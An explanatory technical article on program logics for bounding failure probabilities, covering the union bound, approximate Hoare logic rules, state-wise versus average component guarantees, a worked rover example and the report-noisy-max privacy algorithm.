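# Program logics for composing failure probabilities in probabilistic verification

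## Failure probabilities and the union bound

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that proves limits on how often a system goes wrong when its behaviour depends partly on chance. The chance may come from outside, as when a sensor misreads a scene or a valve sticks, or from the program itself. Many algorithms use random numbers to run faster, at a small risk of a wrong answer. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which checks a number using a few randomly chosen ones. The result is either "certainly composite", which is always right, or "probably prime", which is wrong with a small probability.

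Large systems have many parts that can fail, and engineers usually know far more about each part than about the whole. A laboratory can test one brake many thousands of times, but it can rarely test the complete vehicle often enough to observe a failure expected once in a million trips. Engineers therefore have to calculate the system's failure probability from those of its parts. That calculation needs a justification, because two parts that each fail 1% of the time can make a system that fails 2% of the time, 1% of the time, or almost never if one part is a backup for the other. A program logic provides the justification through rules that combine statements already proved about pieces of a program into a statement about a larger piece. The simplest calculation adds the parts' failure probabilities, and it relies on an inequality called the union bound.

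### Programs, states and distributions

The vocabulary comes from the verification of programs without randomness. A program's state is the values its variables hold at one moment. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation that relates a program to the states before and after it. This notation is called a Hoare triple, and its modern form, used in Apt and Olderog's *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), is {P} S {Q}. S is the program, P is the precondition on the starting state, and Q is the postcondition on the final state. The triple is true if every run of S that starts in a state satisfying P and terminates ends in a state satisfying Q.

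Hoare's example is a program that divides one non-negative whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. The triple needs no further precondition, not even that y is nonzero, because Hoare's triples describe a program's results only "provided that the program successfully terminates". When y = 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs forever.

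The rule of composition makes triples useful for large programs. If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} hold, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} holds, where the semicolon means "and then". The proof about S₂ uses only the condition R from the proof about S₁. A programmer can therefore rewrite S₁ completely without redoing the proof about S₂, as long as the triple for S₁ still holds.

A probabilistic program may also draw values at random, so one starting state can lead to several final states. In a small example from Apt and Olderog, x starts at 1, and the program adds 1 with probability 1/3 or 2 with probability 2/3. Afterwards x is 2 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3. A distribution, such as this one, assigns states probabilities that add up to 1. An event is any property that a single state either has or lacks, such as "x is greater than 2". Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the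 states that have the property, here 2/3.

Programs that may run for ever call for a small amendment. Suppose a program stops with x = 0 nine times in ten and otherwise loops. The probabilities of its final states add up to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the probability that it never stops. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2018), in *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs*, use the term sub-distribution for an assignment whose total may fall short of 1, and they treat a program as a map from each starting state to a sub-distribution over final states. When one program follows another, the probability of getting from state s to state t is a weighted sum over all the intermediate states u:

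Pr[s to t] = Σᵤ Pr[S₁ leads from s to u] × Pr[S₂ leads from u to t].

An ordinary triple is usually too strict for a probabilistic program, because any chance of a bad outcome, however small, makes it false. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) adds a number β, called the failure bound, to the triple, and builds the union bound into the rules of the logic. The triple with β is true if, from every starting state that satisfies P, the probability that Q is false afterwards is at most β. P and Q are still conditions on single states, and only β involves probability. A run that never ends has no final state, so it adds nothing to the probability that Q is false. Anyone who counts such a run as a failure has to bound 1 − Pr[Q] instead.

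### The union bound

Let A and B be two ways in which a system can fail. The union bound is the inequality

Pr[A or B] ≤ Pr[A] + Pr[B].

The proof needs only the definition of an event's probability. The left-hand side is the sum of the probabilities of all states in which at least one of A and B holds. Write out the right-hand side in the same way, state by state. A state in which just one of them holds appears once, and a state in which both hold appears twice. Nothing on the left is missing on the right, and no term is negative, so the right-hand side is at least as large. The excess is the total probability of the states that appear twice, which gives the exact formula:

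Pr[A or B] = Pr[A] + Pr[B] − Pr[A and B].

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a manual for tracing system failures back to component failures, illustrates the formula with one throw of a die. Let A be "the number 2 turns up" and B "an even number turns up". The probabilities of A and B sum to 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, but the probability of A or B is 1/2, because every throw of 2 is also an even throw.

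Applying the inequality repeatedly extends it to any number of failures E₁, …, Eₙ, so the probability that at least one of them happens is at most Pr[E₁] + … + Pr[Eₙ]. Another proof, more informative for programs that run in steps, considers which failure comes first. The events "the first failure is Eᵢ" exclude one another, so their probabilities add up exactly to the probability of at least one failure. Each of these events has probability at most Pr[Eᵢ], since it requires Eᵢ to happen. The union bound therefore exceeds the true probability by the sum, over all i, of the probability that Eᵢ happens after an earlier failure.

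The exact formula for n events has a term for every combination of them. For 20 events, that is more than a million terms, nearly all of them joint probabilities that nobody has measured.

How much the sum overstates the true probability of failure depends on how the failures relate to each other. If they are mutually exclusive, the sum is exact. For example, if a steering motor jams to the left with probability 0.01 and to the right with probability 0.01, and cannot do both on the same attempt, it fails with probability 0.02.

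Suppose instead that the two failures are independent, meaning that whether one occurs doesn't affect the probability of the other. Both then occur with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the probability of at least one failure is 0.0199. The sum, 0.02, is too high by about half a percent. Engineers often use the sum as an estimate, called the "rare event approximation". According to the *Fault Tree Handbook*, it is within about ten percent of the true probability when each event has a probability below 0.1, and any error is on the cautious side. This rule of thumb suits only short lists, because the sum must be small too, and many small probabilities can add up to a large one. For 100 independent failures with probability 0.05 each, the sum is 5, which is useless as a bound on a probability, while the true probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.994.

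The union bound is loosest when failures coincide. Suppose two cameras share a power cable and fail only when it breaks, which happens with probability 0.01. The probability that at least one camera fails is then 0.01, half the union bound of 0.02. The gap widens with more components. For 100 failures of probability 0.001 that always occur together, the bound is 0.1, but the probability of at least one failure is only 0.001. The bound is so much higher because it equals the average number of failures per run, and a run with 100 failures adds 100 times as much to that average as a run with one.

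Failures in engineered systems often occur together. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines common cause failures as failures of two or more components at the same time, or nearly so, for one shared reason. Its examples include check valves that were installed backwards, which went unnoticed because nobody tested them afterwards. Where a single failure is enough to bring the system down, an analyst who overlooks a shared cause and adds the probabilities still gets a valid bound, though a loose one. A system with backups fails only if every copy fails, and an analyst who multiplies the copies' probabilities as if they were independent can get a result that is far too low. NASA warns that neglecting common causes can lead to a significant underestimate of the probability that the system fails.

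The union bound requires no assumption about how the failures are related, which is most of its appeal. It is also the tightest upper bound that can be derived from the separate probabilities alone. When their sum is at most 1, the failures could be mutually exclusive, in which case the probability that at least one occurs is exactly the sum. Proving a smaller bound therefore requires some further fact about the system.

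### A rover at 100 junctions

One example will serve throughout. A rover drives a route with 100 junctions. At each junction an obstacle is present with probability 0.2, independently of everything that has happened before. If an obstacle is present, the rover's camera network (a neural network that looks for obstacles in the camera image) misses it with probability at most 0.001, and the brakes fail with probability at most 0.0001. Either failure causes a collision. As a probabilistic program, the drive looks like this:

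```
crashed := false
repeat 100 times:
    obstacle := true with probability 0.2, otherwise false
    if obstacle:
        missed       := true with probability at most 0.001
        brakesFailed := true with probability at most 0.0001
        if missed or brakesFailed:
            crashed := true
```

The postcondition is that `crashed` is false at the end, and the task is to find a failure bound β for it. There are 200 ways for the drive to go wrong, a camera miss and a brake failure at each of the 100 junctions. A camera miss counts only if an obstacle is there to miss, so its probability at a given junction is 0.2 times a number no larger than 0.001. That product is certainly no larger than 0.001. In the same way 0.0001 is a safe limit for a brake failure. The union bound then gives

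100 × (0.001 + 0.0001) = 100 × 0.0011 = 0.11.

This bound, the plain sum, adds up every component's worst-case failure bound and uses no other information. It guarantees that the probability of a collision somewhere on the route is at most 11%. The camera network contributes 0.10 and the brakes 0.01, so better brakes alone cannot bring the sum below 0.10. The sum grows in proportion to the number of junctions, and on a route with 910 of them it exceeds 1 and no longer gives any information about the probability of a collision.

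The same addition can be used backwards to set targets. If the rover's operator will accept a collision probability of up to 0.01 per drive, it is enough for the two failure bounds at each junction to add up to at most 0.0001, one eleventh of the present 0.0011. An operator who can prove a smaller total for the existing rover may not need to buy components that meet these stricter bounds.

Several kinds of information can lower the 0.11 bound. One is which states the rover reaches, since the plain sum treats every junction as if it had an obstacle, although most are clear. Aguirre and colleagues generalize this by letting the permitted error depend on the value a program has computed, which gives a more precise bound than the largest error over all cases. Another is whether the failures are independent. The example specifies this for the obstacles but not for the camera network, whose misses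 might be unrelated or might all come from the same patch of fog. Independence lowers the total only slightly when failures are rare and any one of them is enough to cause a collision. It matters far more when a second camera must also fail. A third is whether a later component recovers from an earlier failure. If a bumper switch stopped the rover safely after a camera miss, most misses would no longer end in a collision, but the plain sum would still count each one at its full probability.

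## What each component's guarantee must say

The rover's bound of 0.11 is calculated from two figures, 0.001 for a missed obstacle and 0.0001 for a brake failure. A supplier could measure and report such figures in several ways, not all of which justify adding them.

In the union-bound logic of Barthe and colleagues, a bound on a component's failure probability can be used only as the β of a triple, which must hold "from every state satisfying the precondition". For the camera network, the precondition might be "it is daylight and there is an obstacle between 5 and 30 metres ahead", the postcondition "the network reports an obstacle", and β = 0.001. The bound must then hold for an obstacle at 29 metres in the late afternoon as well as for one at 6 metres at noon. A network whose failure probability is well below 0.001 at noon but slightly above it towards evening does not meet this guarantee.

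The phrase "every state" is clear only once the verifier has decided what a state records. As Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a fault in a fixed deterministic program shows up every time the same input and state recur. An image network is usually deterministic in this sense, so if the rover's state included every pixel, the network's failure probability would be 0 from some states and 1 from others, and a single bad image would make β = 0.001 false. So the rover's state records only whether an obstacle is present. The image comes afterwards, and 0.001 is a probability over the images that an obstacle might produce. This works as long as the image at each junction is a fresh random draw. Fog or a dirty lens can last from one junction to the next, so it belongs in the state. The bound must then hold in fog too, or the precondition must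 exclude fog.

Learned components rarely come with a statement of this kind. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a substitute called a perception contract, a simplified model whose possible outputs include everything the real network can output in some part of the environment. A vehicle that provably stays safe with the contract in place of the network also stays safe with the network, as long as it remains in that part of the environment.

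### Matching one component's promise to the next one's assumption

Guarantees combine through a version of Hoare's composition rule. If S₁ leads from P to R with failure bound β₁, and S₂ leads from R to Q with failure bound β₂, then S₁; S₂ leads from P to Q with failure bound β₁ + β₂. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) explains, for a more general logic, that R holds after the first program with probability at least 1 − β₁, so Q holds after the second with probability at least (1 − β₁) − β₂.

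Two suppliers will seldom write the same R, but it is enough that the postcondition of S₁ implies the precondition of S₂. Suppose the camera network guarantees to report an obstacle before it is 5 metres away, and the brakes guarantee to stop the rover within 4 metres on dry ground from a speed of at most 2 metres per second. The distances fit, but the camera network's guarantee doesn't cover speed or ground conditions. The speed limit has to come from another component, such as a speed controller with its own failure bound, and the dry ground from an assumption about the route. If that assumption holds only with some probability, the total must include the probability that it is false. If nothing establishes that the ground is dry, the brakes' failure probability could be anything up to 1, and the figure of 0.0001 can't be used in the sum.

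A mismatch between what one component guarantees and what the next one needs is easy to miss when the data look correct. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that in software where several language models pass results to one another, an early model may pass on a result that is well formed but wrong. For example, a format check can establish that the result is a valid list of hazard codes, while the next step needs it to be the correct list.

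In a loop, the repeated step's postcondition must imply its precondition, or its guarantee may not cover the next iteration. Barthe and colleagues verify the privacy algorithm Sparse Vector, which adds random noise to a threshold and then reports, for each of n queries, whether the answer lies above it. The set-up procedure's postcondition is that the noisy threshold is close to the true one. This is the query procedure's precondition, and the query procedure's postcondition is that the answer is accurate and the threshold is still close. Each procedure call has failure bound β/(n + 1), so the bounds for one set-up and n queries add up to β. The rover's loop needs a similar condition. If driving through a junction can splash mud on the lens, a camera guarantee that requires a clean lens is only sure to apply at the first junction.

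### Guarantees for every state and guarantees on average

A bound that holds from every state satisfying the precondition is a state-wise guarantee. Most published figures for software are average guarantees, which hold only on average over a stated distribution of inputs. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in real use the operational profile. For a deterministic program, Zhao writes the probability of failure as

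Σₓ p(x) × fail(x),

where p(x) is the probability of input x in use, and fail(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. Two people who run the same program on different inputs can therefore have different failure rates.

The tests by Tunctürk and colleagues show how large the difference can be. One small model read the official hazard statements for chemical substances. It made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. If 80% of requests concern substances with several statements, as they assumed, those rates give a failure probability of about 0.34. With 20% it would be about 0.09. (The runs covered only nine substances, ten times each, so the rates themselves are rough.)

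Sometimes a proof needs only an average guarantee. The union bound uses only the probability of each event in the deployed system, which is an average over everything that may have happened earlier. An average from testing is enough if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. The sequencing rule is stricter. It requires the bound for S₂ to hold from every state that satisfies R, because S₁ may leave the system in any of them. Suppose the second component fails on one test input in a thousand, and the first component always outputs that input. The first never fails and the second has an average failure rate of 0.001, but the combination always fails.

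On the rover, the difference shows up in the camera's figure. Suppose the supplier reports that the network is wrong on 0.1% of all the images it receives at junctions. Out of 100,000 images, about 20,000 show an obstacle and about 100 lead to an error. All 100 errors could be missed obstacles, in which case the network misses 0.5% of obstacles, five times the state-wise bound of 0.001. The probability of a miss at any one junction is then 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The brakes still have a state-wise bound, and their failures matter only when there is an obstacle, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.0001. The collision bound is

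100 × (0.001 + 0.2 × 0.0001) = 0.102.

A state-wise bound of 0.001 for every state with an obstacle would permit a total of about 0.022, because the factor of 0.2 would apply to the camera as well. An average error of 0.001 over all images permits a total almost five times as high. The average is even less informative when obstacles are rarer. If one junction in a hundred has an obstacle, a network that is wrong on 0.1% of images might miss one obstacle in ten. A supplier could also improve the average just by reducing false alarms at clear junctions, which would not make the rover safer.

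Separate error rates for each kind of object help. A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class, so it distinguishes missed pedestrians from false alarms. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Murray, 2021) uses one to compute the probability that a car near a pedestrian satisfies its safety requirements from a given starting state. But a single rate for pedestrians still averages over near and distant ones. *The missing link* (2021) notes that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close and harmless when it is far away, and its safety argument counts only the hazardous errors. For the rover, that means a postcondition about obstacles within braking distance.

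### Why average guarantees do not multiply

Multiplying success probabilities looks like an easy way to improve on the sum. If two steps succeed with probabilities of at least 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, the probability that one of them fails would be at most

1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) = β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂.

This formula is wrong for average guarantees. For example, a rover might have to pass two gates, using a different camera at each. Half of its drives are by day, when glare blinds the first camera, and half are at night, when the second cannot see. So each camera fails on half of the drives, but no drive succeeds. The formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the true failure probability is 1. Adding the two cameras' failure probabilities, 0.5 + 0.5, gives the correct result.

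The formula does hold for state-wise guarantees, as Xie shows in *On lightweight Hoare logic of probabilistic programs*. Let p be the probability that the first step fails, so p is at most β₁. If the first step succeeds, the second starts from an allowed state, and from any such state it fails with probability at most β₂. The total failure probability is therefore at most p + (1 − p)β₂. This is largest when p = β₁, which gives the formula. The two steps' failures need not be independent. At the two gates, the second camera's state-wise bound is 1, not 0.5, because it fails with probability 1 at night. With that bound, the formula correctly gives 1.

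### Inputs that change once the system is running

A component's average failure rate in testing may no longer apply when the rest of the system changes the inputs it receives. In *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit give an example in which program B receives its input from a program that computes a square root. B has a failure rate of 0.1 on inputs of zero or less, 0 on inputs from 1 to 100, and 0.02 on larger inputs. Uniform testing over B's whole range would give an average of about 0.06. In their sample of square-root outputs, none is zero or less and about 76% are above 100, so B's failure rate is only about 0.015. A different first program could send B mostly negative numbers, on which it fails most often. Hamlet and colleagues propose that suppliers publish a failure rate for each region of inputs, which the system's designer can then weight by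 how often the system produces inputs in that region.

Giving a separate rate for each region reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Hamlet and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within a region, but a real system may concentrate them where the component fails. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes that a vehicle controller's own choices can move prediction errors away from those in the test data, even within one region. The paper therefore adds a safety margin to each region's bound.

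The effect can build up over many steps. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits. When the learner acts for itself, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because one mistake may lead to situations the expert never demonstrated, where the learner may err at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if the error probability stayed at ε.

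The probability of making at least one mistake does not grow in this way. Until its first mistake, the learner acts exactly as the expert would, so it visits the states on which it was tested. The union bound then limits the probability of any mistake to Tε, or 0.1. If the expert never crashes, 0.1 also bounds the probability that the learner crashes. The average only has to be taken over the states that the system reaches before anything goes wrong. The larger figure matters for costs that accumulate after a mistake.

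This argument fails for continuous actions such as steering angles, where the learner is slightly off from the start, so there is no clear first mistake. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the learner's error when deployed can in this setting exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Language models can also become less reliable after their own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up one number per turn and keep a running sum. Most were almost perfect on the first turn. But among models that answered without intermediate reasoning, even the best had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns reduced later accuracy further. Models that reasoned before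 answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. For the other models, the first-turn error rate is not a state-wise guarantee, because the state includes the conversation so far.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested a possible remedy on a walking robot that crosses rooms full of chairs. A detector draws boxes around the chairs, and the researchers enlarged the boxes to keep the rate of missed obstacles below 15%. They first averaged that rate over both rooms and robot positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of runs. Much of this may be because each run passes through many positions, and a miss at any one of them counts. Changing one weight in the route planner, but not the detector, raised the figure to 64%, although a difference of ten runs in a hundred is weak evidence on its own.

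They then required the boxes to cover every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled positions in a room, and averaged only over rooms. With this change, the robot misjudged free space in 0% of runs with the original planner and 2% with the altered one. This required a much larger margin around each detected chair, 0.75 metres instead of 0.05. The guarantee is state-wise in the robot's position, which the planner influences, and holds on average over the choice of room, which the planner does not affect.

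The two are harder to distinguish when others share the space. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, consider robots that react to one another. If one starts to keep a greater distance, the others move differently, and predictions of their movements may be less accurate than in testing. Updating the robot's own software raises the same difficulty. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), an error threshold estimated under one controller is not directly valid for its successor and needs an allowance for the change.

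### What to demand from a supplier

- The exact version and configuration to which the guarantee applies. Zhao warns that a change in software, hardware or environment can invalidate it.
- A precondition that the buyer can check or that another component guarantees, including every lasting condition that affects failures, such as fog.
- A postcondition strong enough for the next component to rely on, and the procedure that decides whether a result counts as a failure.
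- A failure bound per image, per junction or per hour, with the words "from every state satisfying the precondition". A bound that varies with the input is better still, and the logic of Aguirre and colleagues can use one directly.
- If only an average is available, the distribution behind it and separate rates for each important kind of input.
- A statement of whether the bound still holds on repeated use and after earlier errors.
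- For a bound estimated from tests, the confidence level, which is the probability, over the random draw of test data, that the bound is true.

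## Adding failures step by step with the union-bound Hoare logic

Once every component has a state-wise guarantee, a verifier can add up the failure bounds line by line through the program. Barthe and colleagues' approximate Hoare logic (aHL) has a rule for each way of building a program from smaller pieces.

Barthe and colleagues write ⊢β S : P ⟹ Q for the triple {P} S {Q} with failure bound β. P and Q are conditions on single states, so the verifier can reason about them exactly as for a program without randomness and track the probabilities in one number, β.

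### The rules and where they lose precision

| Rule | What the verifier has proved | Failure bound of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Q is false after one random draw with probability at most β | β |
| Sequence | S₁ has bound β₁, and S₂ has bound β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| Conditional | the two branches have bounds β₁ and β₂ | the larger of β₁ and β₂ |
| Loop | one iteration has bound β, and there are at most k iterations | k × β |
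| Conjunction | the same program achieves Q₁ with bound β₁ and Q₂ with bound β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| Weakening | a triple with bound β | any number above β |

Probabilities enter a proof only through the sampling rule. The verifier chooses a condition on the random value and adds the probability that the condition is false to the failure bound. When the rover arrives at a junction, the verifier can assume that there is no obstacle, which adds 0.2, or assume nothing, which adds 0. Both choices are sound because the rule requires only an upper bound on the probability of being wrong. But the proof then keeps only the condition and the bound, not the rest of the distribution, so neither choice preserves the fact that one junction in five has an obstacle.

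The sequence rule adds the failure probabilities of S₁ and S₂ because S₂ starts from a state that satisfies its precondition unless S₁ has failed. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) gives a small example in which the sum overestimates the failure probability. A program tosses two fair coins, and the postcondition is that both land heads. Each toss fails with probability 0.5, so the sum is 1. The true failure probability is 0.75, and the sum is higher because it counts the runs with two tails twice.

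The test in a conditional is either true or false in any single state, so a run from that state takes only one branch, and the larger of the two branches' failure bounds covers it. The rule loses precision because it treats the branch with the larger bound as certain, even when the program rarely takes it. In another program from Smith and colleagues, a fair coin decides whether the result is wrong with probability p or p/2. The true failure probability is 0.75p, but the rule gives p.

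Taking the larger bound is valid only if both branches rely on the same assumptions about earlier random draws. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and then sets y to 0 whichever way it lands. The probability that the coin lands heads and y ends up at 0 is 0.5, as is the probability for tails. Proving these two bounds separately and taking the larger would give a probability of at most 0.5 that y is 0, when y is always 0. aHL prevents this error because the toss comes before the conditional and has one postcondition that both branches must use.

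The loop rule requires an invariant and a whole-number counter. The invariant is a condition that is true before the loop and that each iteration preserves, except with probability β. The counter starts at k or less, decreases in every iteration, and ends the loop by the time it reaches 0. The loop therefore runs for at most k iterations, and the sequence rule gives a total failure bound of k × β. This bound counts all k iterations even if the loop usually stops after three, and it uses the same β for each. The rule doesn't apply to a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, because no k limits the number of tosses, even though the program stops with probability 1.

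The conjunction rule applies the union bound directly to two postconditions of the same program. Its bound can be too high by a factor of two when the failures coincide, as with the two cameras on one power cable. The weakening rule lets the verifier replace a precondition with a stricter one, a postcondition with a looser one, or a failure bound with a larger one. None of these changes can make a true triple false. The verifier uses weakening to match one supplier's postcondition to the next supplier's precondition, but the weakened triple may be less informative.

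Assignments and other steps without randomness have a failure bound of 0, and for programs built only from such steps the logic is the same as ordinary Hoare logic. The frame rule, also with bound 0, states that a condition on variables a program does not modify still holds after the program runs. Such a condition, once proved, can therefore be carried through a long computation without increasing the total failure bound.

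For the rover, the rules give the plain sum of 0.11. At a junction with an obstacle, the sampling rule gives "`missed` is false" with bound 0.001 and "`brakesFailed` is false" with bound 0.0001. The frame rule preserves the first condition through the second draw, and the sequence rule adds the bounds to get 0.0011. If both variables are false, the program skips the line that sets `crashed` to true. At a clear junction nothing can go wrong, so the bound is 0, but the verifier must raise it to 0.0011 because the conditional rule needs the same bound on both branches. The loop rule then multiplies 0.0011 by 100, with "`crashed` is false" as the invariant and the number of remaining junctions as the counter.

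The proof loses the factor of 0.2 at the conditional, where the bound for a clear junction rises from 0 to 0.0011. A logic that lets bounds differ between branches avoids this increase.

### Report-noisy-max

Barthe and colleagues developed aHL mainly to prove that privacy algorithms are accurate. These algorithms add random noise to their results so that the results reveal little about any one person in a database. Too much noise makes the results useless, so designers also want a guarantee that the results are close to the true values.

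Report-noisy-max picks the best of a finite set R of candidates. A hospital might use it to find the most common of 1,000 diseases, where a disease's score is its number of patients. The algorithm goes through the candidates one at a time, adds noise to each true score, and returns the candidate with the highest noisy score. The noise has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around 0 and becomes exponentially less likely further out. Its size exceeds t with probability

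e^(−εt/2),

where ε sets the level of privacy. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

The goal is a bound on how far the winner's true score can fall below the best one, with total failure probability β. The verifier divides β equally among the |R| candidates, where |R| is the size of R, and looks for the tolerance t that a single draw exceeds with probability β/|R|. Solving e^(−εt/2) = β/|R| gives

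t = (2/ε) ln(|R|/β).

The loop invariant is that every candidate examined so far has a noisy score within t of its true score. Each iteration changes only one noisy score, so the frame rule keeps the earlier scores accurate and adds no failure probability. The new score is accurate except with probability β/|R|, where |R| is the initial number of candidates. Every iteration removes one candidate from R, so the loop runs |R| times, and the loop rule gives a total failure probability of at most |R| × β/|R| = β. A separate invariant, with bound 0, is that the current choice has the highest noisy score so far.

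The rest involves no probability. Call the winner w and take any other candidate r. The true score of w is at least its noisy score minus t. That noisy score is at least as high as the noisy score of r, which in turn is at least the true score of r minus t. So the winner's true score is less than r's by at most

2t = (4/ε) ln(|R|/β).

With 1,000 candidates, β = 0.05 and ε = 1, the tolerance is about 19.8 and the bound is about 39.6. With probability at least 95%, the disease the algorithm reports has at most 39 fewer patients than the most common one.

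The sampling rule needs a careful check because any mistake in it carries over into the total. The formula for the noise is exact if the noise can take any real value. Barthe and colleagues state it for noise in whole-number steps, where the probability it gives can be slightly too low. In the example, an error above 19.8 must then be at least 20. The probability of that is about 0.000057 instead of 0.00005, so the total is 0.057. Rounding the tolerance up to 20 repairs the proof and makes the bound 40.

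The thousand-fold union bound reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Each draw may fail only a thousandth as often, but the tolerance has to grow only by (2/ε) ln 1000 because the probability of a large error falls exponentially. The bound is 21.2 for ten candidates, 39.6 for a thousand and 67.2 for a million. If the probability of an error above t fell only as 1/t², a thousand times as many candidates would require a tolerance about 32 times as large. The rover's operator cannot trade accuracy for reliability in this way, because the camera's bound is fixed at 0.001 and the sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of junctions.

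The noise draws are independent, but using this fact would barely help. The exact probability that at least one exceeds the tolerance is 0.0488 instead of 0.05, and an exact calculation would lower the accuracy bound from 39.6 to 39.5.

Independence matters far more when the program adds the noisy values together. Smith and colleagues verify an algorithm that returns the sum of |Q| noisy answers. With ε = 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the union bound puts each of 1,000 answers within about 9.9 of the truth, so the sum is within about 9,900. But most of the errors cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 45 and stays within about 90 of zero 95% of the time. A logic that records only a tolerance for each answer cannot prove this, and Barthe and colleagues list reasoning about independence among the things aHL does not support.

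Ordinary reasoning about a program can sometimes reduce the number of failures to add. Barthe and colleagues show this with Online Multiplicative Weights, a larger algorithm that answers a stream of questions about a private database. It maintains an artificial copy of the database and answers from the copy whenever the copy is accurate enough. Otherwise it corrects the copy and answers from the real data with fresh noise. It uses the Sparse Vector algorithm to choose between the two.

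The proof shows, without using probability, that a quantity starts at a known value, falls by at least a fixed amount with each correction, and never becomes negative. So there are at most c corrections, however many questions arrive. The proof allots half of the permitted failure probability to Sparse Vector and divides the other half among c noisy answers. If it had added a noise failure for every question, the tolerance would have grown with the number of questions instead.

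### A sharper rule for sequences

The example with two coins suggests that the sequence rule can do better than add. Xie proposes replacing the sum with the bound already derived for state-wise guarantees, which does not assume independence:

1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) = β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂.

For the two coins, the rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, the exact answer. Xie also proves that the rule is tight, meaning that some programs fail with exactly this probability. Plain addition is never exact for a sequence when both state-wise bounds are above 0, because the sequence's failure probability is always below β₁ + β₂.

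Applying the rule to k iterations of a loop gives 1 − (1 − β)^k in place of k × β. For the rover, the bound becomes

1 − (0.999 × 0.9999)^100 ≈ 0.104,

a modest improvement on 0.11. In general, the rule reduces a small total by a fraction of roughly half that total, which is about 5% of 0.11 but only 0.5% of 0.01. Its main benefit is on long runs. At 910 junctions the plain sum exceeds 1, while the sharper bound is about 0.63 and still says something.

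The conjunction rule cannot be improved in this way. Its two postconditions concern the same run, and their failures may be mutually exclusive, like the steering motor jamming to the left and jamming to the right. In that case, the probability that either failure occurs is exactly the sum of their probabilities.

### Versions for other tools and languages

Many verification tools work only on programs without randomness. Barthe and colleagues make aHL proofs usable in such tools by translating them into ordinary Hoare logic. The translation adds a variable, x_β, that starts at 0 and holds the failure probability accumulated so far. It also replaces each random draw with a call to a procedure that returns some value satisfying the chosen condition and increases x_β by the price of that condition. An aHL triple {P} S {Q} with bound β becomes the ordinary triple

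{P and x_β = 0} S′ {Q and x_β ≤ β},

where S′ is the translated program. For the rover, x_β rises by 0.0011 at every junction with an obstacle. The postcondition has to hold on every path, including one with obstacles at all 100 junctions, so the result is again 0.11.

*Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* extends the logic to programs that take other programs as inputs. For example, a patrol routine might take any manoeuvre as input and perform it at each stop. The verifier proves the routine correct once for all manoeuvres that satisfy the stated triple. The rule for repetition bounds the total failure probability by δ + K × δ′, where δ is the failure bound of the starting step, δ′ is that of the repeated step, and K is the maximum number of repetitions. The logic also covers calls made by an adversary's code. The same rules work in a second logic, where the conditions are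 numbers and the conclusions concern averages.

Gomes, Baillot and Gaboardi (2025), in *A Kleene Algebra with Tests for Union Bound Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, turn the logic into algebra. Their system, aGKAT, represents programs as expressions, with a product for "and then". A test is also a program, which does nothing if the test is true and abandons the run if it is false. The statement c ◁ β means that, from every starting state, c runs to a successful end with probability at most β. A triple then takes the form

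P · S · (not Q) ◁ β.

If S starts in a state where P is true, the probability that it finishes in a state where Q is false is at most β.

Seven axioms describe how ◁ behaves. Gomes and colleagues use them, together with the usual equations for programs, to derive every aHL rule except those for assignments and random draws, which depend on what the particular statements do. The derived rules include the loop rule, even though none of the seven axioms involves loops.

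If c₁ ◁ β₁ and c₂ ◁ β₂, then one axiom gives c₁ · c₂ ◁ β₁ × β₂. Gomes and colleagues apply this axiom to a program that tosses a fair coin. If the coin shows 1, the program tosses again and sets y to the second result; otherwise it sets y to 0. The program ends with y = 0 if the first toss shows 0, with probability 1/2, or if the tosses show 1 and then 0, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The axioms give the bound 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is exact.

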